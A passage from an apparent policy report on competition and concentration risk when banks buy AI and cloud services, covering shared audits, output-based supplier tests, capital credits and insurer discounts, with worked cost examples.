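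Audit rights are of limited help. The 58% of smaller American banks that have them would still need specialists to use them, and a provider with thousands of customers can't let each one inspect its data centres. Several banks can share an audit and its cost. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a strong enough independent audit removed the harm no matter how hard it was for customers to leave, which favours auditors whom the provider neither chooses nor pays. FedRAMP's outside assessors did not meet that standard.

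### Minimum standards

Standards would do most for competition if they tested what a system does instead of relying on a description of how its maker works. A test for debt letters could give every supplier the same 10,000 invented accounts and count the wrong balances in the letters. A small debt-collection company could pass it as easily as OpenAI, perhaps more easily. A standard that required a 200-page description of the supplier's governance would favour suppliers that already had one.

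The supplier would still have to pay for the test, and as with FedRAMP's reviews, the cost per customer would be highest for small suppliers. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by publishing the accounts and the scoring method, so that suppliers could fix errors before paying for the official test. Regulators would have to change the accounts regularly to keep suppliers from training on them.

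Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a November paper by techUK, a trade group for British technology companies, on how more competition and choice in AI and cloud supply could help financial services. According to Wraight, techUK argues that sovereignty depends on control and choice. A bank can meet that goal while buying from large foreign providers, provided it can leave them.

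### Rewarding the bank that differs

In the earlier example of 100 banks sharing one provider, a bank that left would lose £10,000 a year while other people gained £20,000. A supervisor could make leaving worthwhile by letting the bank hold slightly less capital against operational failures. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, a reduction of a little over £100,000 would be enough. The supervisor would have to be confident that the bank's own systems were sound, or it would be rewarding the bank for becoming more fragile.

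It would also have to check that the bank's new suppliers don't all run on its existing cloud, which the EU's registers may not show. But a credit could be worthwhile even if it led banks only to other famous providers. In the earlier example, using four large providers instead of one cut the expected harm from £25 million to £6 million a year, although no small supplier gained a customer.

Insurers could offer a larger reward without any new rule. The insurer in that example promised £10 million to each of 100 banks, so while they share a provider it must be able to pay £1 billion at once. If keeping that money available costs 8% a year, the annual cost is £80 million, or £800,000 per bank. A bank that moved to independent systems would raise its own expected claims from £50,000 to £100,000 a year but save the insurer nearly all of the £800,000. The insurer could offer it a discount of several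 hundred thousand pounds and still save money. An international insurer that spreads its risks over many industries would save less, and no insurer can offer the discount unless it knows which of its customers depend on the same companies.
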